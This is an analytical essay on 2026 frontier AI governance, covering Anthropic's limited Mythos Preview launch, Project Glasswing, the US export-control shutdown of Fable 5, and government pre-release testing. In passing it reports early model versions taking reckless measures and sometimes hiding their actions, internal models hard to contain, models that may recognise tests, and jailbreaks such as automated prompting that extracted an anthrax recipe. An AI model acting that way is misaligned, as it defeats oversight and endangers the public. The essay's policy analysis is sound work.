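Anthropic may have given up less by limiting the launch of its Mythos model than headlines implied. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, said it had never formally planned to make this version generally available. A small group of outsiders was already trying the model, and Graham said Anthropic decided on the limited launch after "overwhelmingly clear" feedback.

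Before the launch, Anthropic briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American infrastructure from attack. Defense One (2026) reported that the briefings included the US centre. A company official would not tell Axios whether Anthropic had also briefed the Pentagon, with which it was feuding. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* describes a call about a week before the launch in which Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI safety with the heads of leading technology companies. There is much less public evidence of what Anthropic told other governments in advance. Canada's AI minister was still arranging to meet the company on 13 April.

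AISI probably began testing the model before the announcement, although it published the results afterwards. Anthropic wrote in the system card that government organisations had tested the model, and it summarised an outside evaluation of an "early snapshot" without naming the evaluator. The snapshot succeeded on a simulated corporate network and failed on an industrial range. AISI later published results with the same pattern, so it was very likely the evaluator.

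On 16 June a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had access to "both Mythos and Fable before they were released", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The statement may not apply to April, because the minister could have meant Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched with Fable 5 a week earlier.

It is unclear whether AISI's findings reached Anthropic before the company decided to withhold the model. Anthropic wrote that it used the outside tests in its overall risk assessment, but it attributed the limited release to its own findings. There is no good evidence that AISI's testing changed the decision.

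In April, no government seems to have had a ready way to make Anthropic share the model. Even the US government had to bargain. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the White House and the company were discussing terms under which agencies might use it. In Britain, AISI depended on developers' goodwill. When a member of parliament asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive abilities, Narayan replied for the government in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AISI's role was to build evidence to inform government decisions. The EU's enforcement powers did not begin until August.

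Anthropic also interpreted its own duty to publish. Its policy requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. It published one on 7 April. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, argues that this was too late because some launch partners had received the model well before then. It was late only if giving a model to a few companies counts as public deployment. Anthropic treats at least some limited releases as public, which gives the complaint some support, but nobody outside the company had the authority to decide the question.

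Knowing its own model well did not help Anthropic predict its rivals' progress. Graham expected other companies to release models with similar capabilities in six to 18 months. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. The lead was therefore shorter than Graham had forecast on at least one important measure, though he wasn't clearly wrong, because the newer version of Mythos Preview was still ahead on harder tests.

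### Project Glasswing and who got in

Many participants in Project Glasswing use Mythos Preview to write fixes or to check new software before release, as well as to search for flaws. Anthropic's terms limit them to cybersecurity work, and its monitoring systems look for signs of misuse, such as someone developing a computer worm. The monitors don't block requests, because a defender testing a system often needs to do what an attacker would do. The programme's safety therefore depends heavily on choosing trustworthy participants.

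Anthropic set participants' prices at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. If the first 50 or so participants had equally shared the $100 million in credits on offer, each would have received about $2 million. The credits are a large subsidy for defence and could have protected people, but they could also have been good marketing, because they introduce major companies to an expensive product they may later pay for.

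On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in eight weeks, an average of about 200 each. A flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix, so the number fixed would be a better measure of how much Glasswing had helped than the number found. Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck.

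The new participants came from more than 15 countries and included operators of power, water and healthcare systems. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The company consulted the US government about the expansion, and the White House had objected to an earlier plan to admit more companies. Anthropic therefore did not have complete control over membership, but the US government was the only one known to have had a say.

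Public bodies got access at very different times.

| Public body | When it had access to Mythos Preview | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Probably before 7 April | Testing the model |
| Some US agencies | By 21 April | Not fully public |
| CISA | By June | Cyber defence |
| Canada's Cyber Centre | By 2 June | Cyber defence |

CISA, the main US civilian cyber defence agency, surprisingly lacked access at first, even though Anthropic had briefed it before the launch. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that other US agencies were already using the model while CISA was not. The delay wasn't necessarily Anthropic's fault, since the White House was handling agencies' requests. A US official told Defense One (2026) that even after CISA gained access, the White House had not set clear parameters for how the agency should use the model.

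Canada's government joined Project Glasswing eight weeks after the announcement. Solomon, the AI minister, confirmed on 2 June that it had joined through the Cyber Centre, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). He would not say which companies had access, and Anthropic declined to name them. A Canadian hospital or power company outside the programme could not easily find out whether its suppliers were part of it.

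Anthropic looked for participants whose software many others rely on. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect the most people when access is limited, but it favours suppliers with worldwide customers. Software used only in Canada, which has roughly 41 million people, could not reach that figure. Smaller national systems could still get in, because the figure described most participants and was not a stated condition of entry. But a government might put its own tax or benefits system first, while a company trying to protect the most people worldwide would rank that system much lower.

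Governments outside the programme benefited when participants fixed widely used software, but they needed Anthropic's agreement to check their own code with the best tool available. In July, the European Commission found a public explanation of Anthropic's choices lacking. Such an explanation would at least have let an excluded government see whether it had failed a security requirement or ranked too low.

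### The release of Fable 5

Nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasted the release with the company's view in April that no existing safeguards were sufficient. On 2 June, only a week before the release, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards" that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet developed.

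Anthropic may have finished the safeguards that week, published the statement when it was already out of date, or settled for a different kind of safeguard. On 2 June it said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, because the same request can come from an attacker or a defender. Fable 5 avoids part of that problem by passing requests about hacking to a weaker model. This safeguard can be strong without being precise if customers accept that it will sometimes block harmless work. The last explanation therefore fits the design well, but it doesn't establish that the safeguards were strong enough.

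The company had good public reasons to move quickly, arguing that hundreds of thousands of organisations would need advanced tools to defend themselves, far too many to admit to Glasswing one by one. It also had commercial reasons. It had filed confidentially on 1 June to sell shares to the public, and a powerful model earns far more from general customers than from 200 selected ones. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered, because both favoured release.

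AISI tested Fable 5 before the launch. The minister told the Lords that AISI had used its early access to identify risks, but gave no findings in that answer. The most important evidence would be how long skilled testers needed to get past the safeguards, because Fable 5's underlying abilities were already known to be high. That question became urgent three days after launch, when the US government acted on a reported jailbreak and Anthropic suspended the model.

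Anthropic also decided who could test its later models. It gave American bodies access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it on 1 September, but not AISI, according to a Financial Times report described in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic did not publicly explain why. In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson responded that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Testing OpenAI's model didn't help Britain assess Anthropic's. The British government had relied on early access in April and June, but by September it had apparently lost that access for one of the most capable models in the world.

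### OpenAI's restricted access

OpenAI was reportedly planning something similar to Glasswing in April. A single unnamed source told Axios that the company was finalising a model comparable to Mythos Preview and would release it only to a small set of companies through an existing programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. If the source was right, two competitors had chosen much the same approach at about the same time, though no law required it.

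The similarity ended when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. The release reduced the benefit of Anthropic's restraint, because attackers could use GPT-5.5 instead, and gave Anthropic a commercial reason to find a way to release its own model.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Choosing trustworthy customers is a reasonable response to the risk of misuse, but it helps much less when the model itself may do things nobody asked for, because that can happen to a careful customer too.

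The September halt is good evidence that staff warnings can stop a launch even when competitors are moving quickly. But OpenAI made the decision itself and could choose when to resume.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but not for hacking. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects as much progress across the company in one year as it would normally make in two, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. The company applied this test several times in 2026, and its conclusion changed.

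In April Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not meet the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its measure of capabilities had been rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysts placed the change in trend. Anthropic attributed the increase to advances by human researchers. It admitted that this was its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive.

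Staff also estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that the overall pace of research progress had still less than doubled, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and working faster doesn't give them more of it. This reasoning is sound, but the size of the adjustment depends on the company's estimates of how much each factor matters.

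The August assessment was much closer. Anthropic reported that leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, the non-profit evaluator, saw the private version and calculated that its figures implied 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The estimates depend so much on method that the difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to show whether the models had crossed it.

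On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day, in an amended filing for its share sale, it stated that the company had met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic based the second on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

Anthropic deserves some credit for this reading of its rule. Benchmark results come after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for proof could pass the threshold months before admitting it. Anthropic acknowledged in the 2 November version of the filing that at least once it had noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

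But Anthropic hasn't published the forecasts behind the decision, so outsiders can't check them. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic told investors about a major safety finding first, perhaps because American law penalises companies that mislead investors in such filings.

Anthropic also largely decides the consequences. Its plans at this threshold include recording critical development work, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and doing more security research. The policy also has stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Sam McCandlish, the official responsible for the policy, is a co-founder of Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He is therefore not independent of the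 company, though he may still judge these questions honestly and well.

Anthropic can rewrite the policy too. In February, the month staff started using Mythos Preview, it adopted a version that no longer tied each capability threshold to a fixed level of protection and put more weight on an overall judgement of risk. This change can be an improvement when old tests become too easy, but it makes it harder for an outsider to say that the company has broken a rule.

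### The six-week delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay applied to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company moved the start of pre-training from November to January. Some news reports, including Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead called the delay a pause in releasing new models.

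The company planned to use the delay to make its models harder to steal and to improve their alignment, or how well their behaviour fits human intentions and values. It had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

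Delaying training is a stronger precaution than delaying release, because a model that doesn't exist can't be stolen or misused inside the company. Six weeks is also a significant delay when, by Amodei's estimate, the leading American companies are only a few months apart. But he set the higher standard himself. He also left the decision to extend the delay with the company, saying it could continue "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

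Investors did not seem to mind the pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, rose about 7% after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since other news could have moved the price, but it does not support the idea that shareholders will punish every safety measure. They might react differently to a six-month delay.

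Anthropic was more hesitant to adopt a measure that could put it at a lasting disadvantage. Amodei proposed that the whole industry wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try waiting 14 days. The shorter wait is understandable if competitors won't wait at all, but it suggests that a company acting alone will do less than it proposes for the whole industry.

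Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can draw others towards safer practices, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to do the right thing. He also accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. His strategy gives Anthropic a safety reason to stay near the front, where it would want to be anyway for commercial reasons. Outsiders therefore learn most about its priorities from decisions where safety and revenue conflict, such as the delay.

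### Models that stay inside the company

Six days before Amodei's announcement, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits first.

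Two dozen sources are enough to show that the worry is real and fairly common, but not what share of staff hold it. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist. The sources gave no test results that an outsider could examine, so the report is much weaker evidence about how dangerous the models are.

In the replies Mills reported, neither company disputed that staff were worried. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

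In the spring, early versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks staff had given them, and in rare cases seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic considered the final version its best-aligned model, but thought it probably posed more alignment risk than any earlier model, partly because staff trusted it with more work and watched it less closely.

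## Cases in which the US government decided

American officials also limited who could use the strongest models. They issued a legal order only once, in June 2026. In late April and late June they objected or made a request, and the companies complied. News reports in July described a broader policy of choosing who got new models, which a White House official denied.

| Intervention | Form | Notice to the company | Result |
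|---|---|---|---|
| Late April, Mythos Preview | Objection to wider access | Before the expansion | Anthropic expanded access about five weeks later |
| 12 June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export-control order | Reportedly 90 minutes | Both models went offline worldwide, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July |
| Late June, GPT-5.6 | Request to limit the launch | Before the launch | OpenAI began with a small group of partners |
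| July, future models | Reported control over who gets access | Unknown | Disputed |

### The objection to a larger Glasswing

In April, Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos Preview, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The White House opposed the plan because of concerns about security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which relied on an anonymous official.

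The security argument is that every new participant gives someone another opportunity to steal or misuse access. On computing power, The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that White House adviser David Sacks and other officials thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already using the model, so a shortage could have slowed the government's own work. If that was the worry, officials were acting partly to protect the government's own access as a customer.

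Politics may have played a part too. The administration and Anthropic had only recently begun to repair relations after the company refused to let the military use its software without conditions, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). But hostility alone is a weak explanation, because the White House was also looking for a way to bring Anthropic back into federal use.

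Officials published no evidence for the objection and named no law as its basis. The objection didn't last long. On 2 June, after consulting the government, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, twice as many as it had first proposed. Officials may have changed their minds, or Anthropic may have addressed their concerns, but the objection seems to have delayed the expansion, not reduced it.

### The executive order of 2 June

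On the day Anthropic announced that expansion, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). He told agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would apparently not qualify.

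Agencies also had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer could ask whether a model it was still building would be covered. It could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. Trusted partners may get a model weeks before the public does, so the government could get it much more than a month before the public. Some press accounts instead described the 30 days as the period before public release.

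Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Elsewhere in the order, he preserved every agency's existing legal authority and ruled out using the order itself as grounds to sue the government. The protection for companies was therefore limited. The Commerce Department could still use export controls, and did so ten days later.

From the start, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) questioned whether the government might use voluntary early access to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions from developers.

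### The export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the weeks before Fable 5's public launch on 9 June, Anthropic worked with US officials, AISI and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. Soon after the launch, the White House learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of those safeguards.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

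Export controls usually restrict goods and technology that leave the country, but under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. The Commerce Department has controlled some software, such as encryption tools, for decades. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June order the first known use of these powers on a particular frontier model.

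The department can also act against one company without first publishing a general rule, by notifying it in an "is informed" letter that it needs an export licence for a particular product. A legal analysis on Mondaq describes the action against Anthropic as part of a growing reliance on such company-specific tools. They are quick, but they give other developers little information about what could get their own models restricted.

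#### Why everyone lost access

The ban covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the ban also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

Business customers made the problem harder because many connect their own software to Anthropic's models, so the person making a request may never log in to an Anthropic account. A Canadian engineer at a firm in Ohio, for example, could have used Fable 5 through an internal tool without Anthropic knowing. With so little time, switching off both models for everyone was the only sure way to comply.

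Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information about users' citizenship and nationality. American users might therefore keep their access under a future ban on foreigners.

Officials may have wanted a complete shutdown anyway. According to the Canadian newsletter The Peak, Sacks claimed that Anthropic had refused to "fix the jailbreak or de-deploy the model". If so, officials had already asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, and the company could obey the ban only by doing so.

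#### The government's case and the replies

A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the administration had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate and used export controls only as "a last resort". According to InfoQ (2026), Sacks presented the order as temporary, writing that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release as soon as possible.

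The letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company replied that the finding was minor and that other public models had the same abilities. It warned that recalling models over findings like this would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can make its safeguards perfect. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and open process set by law.

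In an open letter, more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made much the same point about other models. They were well placed to judge whether an ability was routine for network defenders, but it is unclear how many had seen Amazon's report.

In its account of Fable 5's return, Anthropic wrote that it had tested several weaker models and that they could do what Fable 5 had done in the report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so anyone with the report could repeat the tests. The government published nothing comparable. Officials had only hours to decide, and they might reasonably have feared that a small gap in the safeguards would lead somebody to a larger one. Those reasons support a pause of a few days better than they support one of eighteen days.

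The ban on Mythos 5 is harder to justify. Mythos 5's users were selected Glasswing partners who already had the model with fewer safeguards, so bypassing Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. The order stopped them from using Mythos 5 to protect software.

#### How the order ended

Talks on 15 June ended without an agreement, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, Fortune (2026) reported. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, even for deemed exports.

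Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Under the same terms, Mythos 5 would remain limited to approved American organisations, which kept much of the restriction in place after the legal order ended. Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend access to other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

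Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it blocked more harmless requests too. The company promised government testers early access to future models that were a major advance in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also offered the testers staff and computing power.

According to Anthropic, researchers at the US centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's specialists thought well of the safeguards that had worried the White House. But this is Anthropic's summary, and the centre does not appear to have published its tests.

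Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon finding would have scored low on the first measure. An agreed scale might have shortened the dispute in June by clarifying what each side had to prove.

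### The request about GPT-5.6

On 24 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the company to release its next model first to a short list of trusted partners. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview, Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

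The concern was what people might do with a sufficiently capable model, but officials do not appear to have published any test of GPT-5.6 that prompted the request. They also named no law requiring OpenAI to comply. Trump's June executive order let developers and officials choose early partners together, but the framework for doing so was not due for another five weeks. The order used the word "collaborate", which suggests less control than officials have when they approve each customer.

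OpenAI complied. According to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026), Altman hoped for a wider release if the preview went well. OpenAI may have thought the caution sensible, since it already had its own restricted-access programme. The government had also just taken a competitor's models offline, so refusing would have looked risky.

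The request was much less disruptive than the June order. Nobody had built GPT-5.6 into a product yet, so no hospital or software company lost a tool it relied on. That is a good reason for a government to raise concerns before a launch, even when it has the power to act afterwards.

### The July reports and the White House denial

On 17 July CNBC reported that the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. Its story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two people familiar with the matter. One of them said that future restricted releases would need explicit government approval for each partner.

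A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that testing is voluntary. The official wrote that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

That statement is hard to reconcile with what Commerce Secretary Lutnick had written publicly about two weeks earlier. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* quotes him as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Altman had also used the word "approving". No law requires a company to get approval, and the White House official may have meant only that. But a company that expects an export-control order if it refuses has less freedom than the official implied.

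The White House had also just launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where government and industry would find and fix software flaws together. One of CNBC's sources said it would let the White House decide which companies get new models. The June order did not give the clearinghouse that role, so either the source was mistaken or the administration had expanded what the clearinghouse would do.

The evidence for a standing policy of choosing customers is thus fairly weak, much weaker than the evidence for the June order. In September a senior official said that reviewing models before American partners abroad received them had been "our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This gives only partial support, because it suggests that the government regularly reviewed models first, and reviewing a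 model is a smaller power than choosing its customers.

In June, Sacks defended taking Fable 5 offline. But when the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 that July, he worried about the drawbacks of such controls and warned that other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down".

### What four cases can establish

Like a medical case report, which describes a single patient, the American interventions can prove that something is possible, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens or whether intervening works.

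The June order shows that the US government can make a model unavailable worldwide within hours. It worked because Anthropic was an American company that controlled access to the model and chose to obey. The same order would do little to restrict a model that people had already downloaded, such as an open-weight one.

It is much less clear whether the order prevented any harm. An outsider would need to know whether attackers were already exploiting the weakness and whether they could have switched to another model. Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. The order's drawbacks are easier to see, because Fable 5 had already been released to hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count, and defenders lost access to Mythos 5.

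It is also unclear whether officials applied a consistent standard. Anthropic said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could match what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report, yet GPT-5.5 stayed available. Officials may have had secret evidence that Fable 5 was more dangerous, or they may have reacted to the finding that happened to reach them. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without published criteria or evidence.

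Four is probably an undercount too. The public learned of the April objection and the GPT-5.6 request through the press, so the count would not include any request that both sides kept quiet. It would also not include cases in which officials examined a model and decided not to intervene, which would be just as useful for judging how well the government tells dangerous models from safe ones.

### The review framework after 1 August

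The White House said it finished the framework on time. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

Trump had asked agencies to design the framework with developers. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before a White House meeting on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, though Anthropic had worked with officials on the general approach for ten weeks by the end of June. At the meeting, the companies reviewed what Fortune (2026) called the current draft, so the framework may not yet have been finished.

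Keeping some of the framework secret is defensible. If the government published its exact tests, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and an adversary could learn which abilities worried officials most. But these risks don't explain why the ordinary procedure is secret. The government could tell a company how long a review takes, or how to dispute the result, without revealing any of the test questions.

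Secrecy also favours companies with good White House access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported complaints from smaller labs. A company that had not attended the briefing would have to decide whether to volunteer for a process it couldn't read about. In September a coalition from the left and right called for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Their absence matters because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so any review has to happen before release.

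No public version of the framework appears to exist as of early December, so outsiders must infer how the process works from the June order and from what officials and companies have said since. A developer can apparently ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access and agree on the first users with officials. The government wants to finish its review before foreign testers begin. Semafor reported that the framework was expected to resemble evaluations already under way, so it may have changed existing practice less than outsiders might assume from its secrecy.

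#### The September accord

On 29 September Trump signed a separate accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. The accord's text is public, unlike the framework's.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord imposes no new regulatory requirements. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said he saw "tremendous self-policing".

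The companies got their first firm dates on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committees meet by then. The accord is too new to have much of a track record.

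Even if the companies meet every date, the auditors will report to the companies' own boards. A good auditor could catch a failure that staff had missed, and a board might then delay a release. If a board went ahead anyway, the government would have much the same choice as in June, between persuading the company and using a power such as export controls.

### Effects on Canada and Britain

The June order, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for allies. A British researcher at AISI who had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch would have been barred from using the model three days after the launch. No public evidence indicates that the US government consulted Canada or Britain first. Officials were still arguing with Anthropic in the hours before they acted, so they had little time to consult allies.

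Canada's Cyber Centre had joined Project Glasswing ten days earlier. The order did not cover Mythos Preview, so the centre probably kept access to that model. If it had already started using Mythos 5, it would have lost access to that one. The partial restoration on 26 June applied only to American organisations.

Private users in Canada lost access to Fable 5 until 1 July. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government, alleging that the loss had significantly harmed its business. Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court, so Legion's case may be more likely to show whether export-control law allows such an order.

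Vass Bednar, who runs a Canadian policy institute, told The Peak that access to American AI could become "another bargaining chip for the Trump administration". The newsletter added that the shutdown might push users towards open models such as Kimi, which no government can switch off remotely. That could undermine the shutdown's security purpose, because Kimi K3's safeguards did little to stop simulated attacks in July's tests.

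In a further American request in September, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AISI new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A US official said the White House wanted time to secure American systems first.

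The request probably explains why AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of American organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute could still test models representing the main advances across the industry.

A short delay for an American review is reasonable, since a government may need time to fix its own systems. But AISI's findings are most useful while a developer can still change its plans, and a long enough delay would mean the findings arrived after the release. Other countries would also lose out, since they use AISI's work too. Canada's bank regulator and Australia's signals intelligence agency had both drawn on its test of Mythos Preview in April.

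In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was again testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited conversations with the US government but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. The British government did not name every model AISI was testing, so it was unclear whether they included Anthropic's newest ones.

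## What a government needs to test models before release

A government testing body needs access to models as well as money, and even with both it can run short of time, staff or permission to publish. This autumn, Britain lost early access to some new American models and regained it within about a month, with no change in British law. It lost access even though Britain's AISI is the best-funded government agency that regularly tests such models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

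### Early access to the right versions

A government that first sees a model on release day can still warn the public, but attackers may already be using any weakness it finds. If it tests the model earlier, the developer can fix the weakness quietly before release. AISI's testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The testers pass such findings to the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back.

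Testers need a version of the model without safeguards, to see what it can do, and the finished product, to see how much of that a determined customer could get it to do.

A refusal is hard to interpret when testers have only the finished product. In a test that The New York Times watched, a chatbot first declined to explain how to make anthrax, but gave a recipe after thousands of automated prompts. A tester who had stopped at the first refusal might have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge.

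Knowing how a company trained a model would also help, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. The New York Times says AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train the top models, while AISI describes "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches". Both could be true if companies explain their general methods but withhold the details of particular models.

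Even access before release may come too late. Companies use their strongest models internally for months, so a test shortly before the public launch can't prevent an accident inside the company.

### Enough time

President Trump's June order asked developers to give the government access for up to 30 days. That is plenty of time to run the tests, because a typical attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra at AISI's hardest range took 15.4 hours and a laboratory can run many attempts at once.

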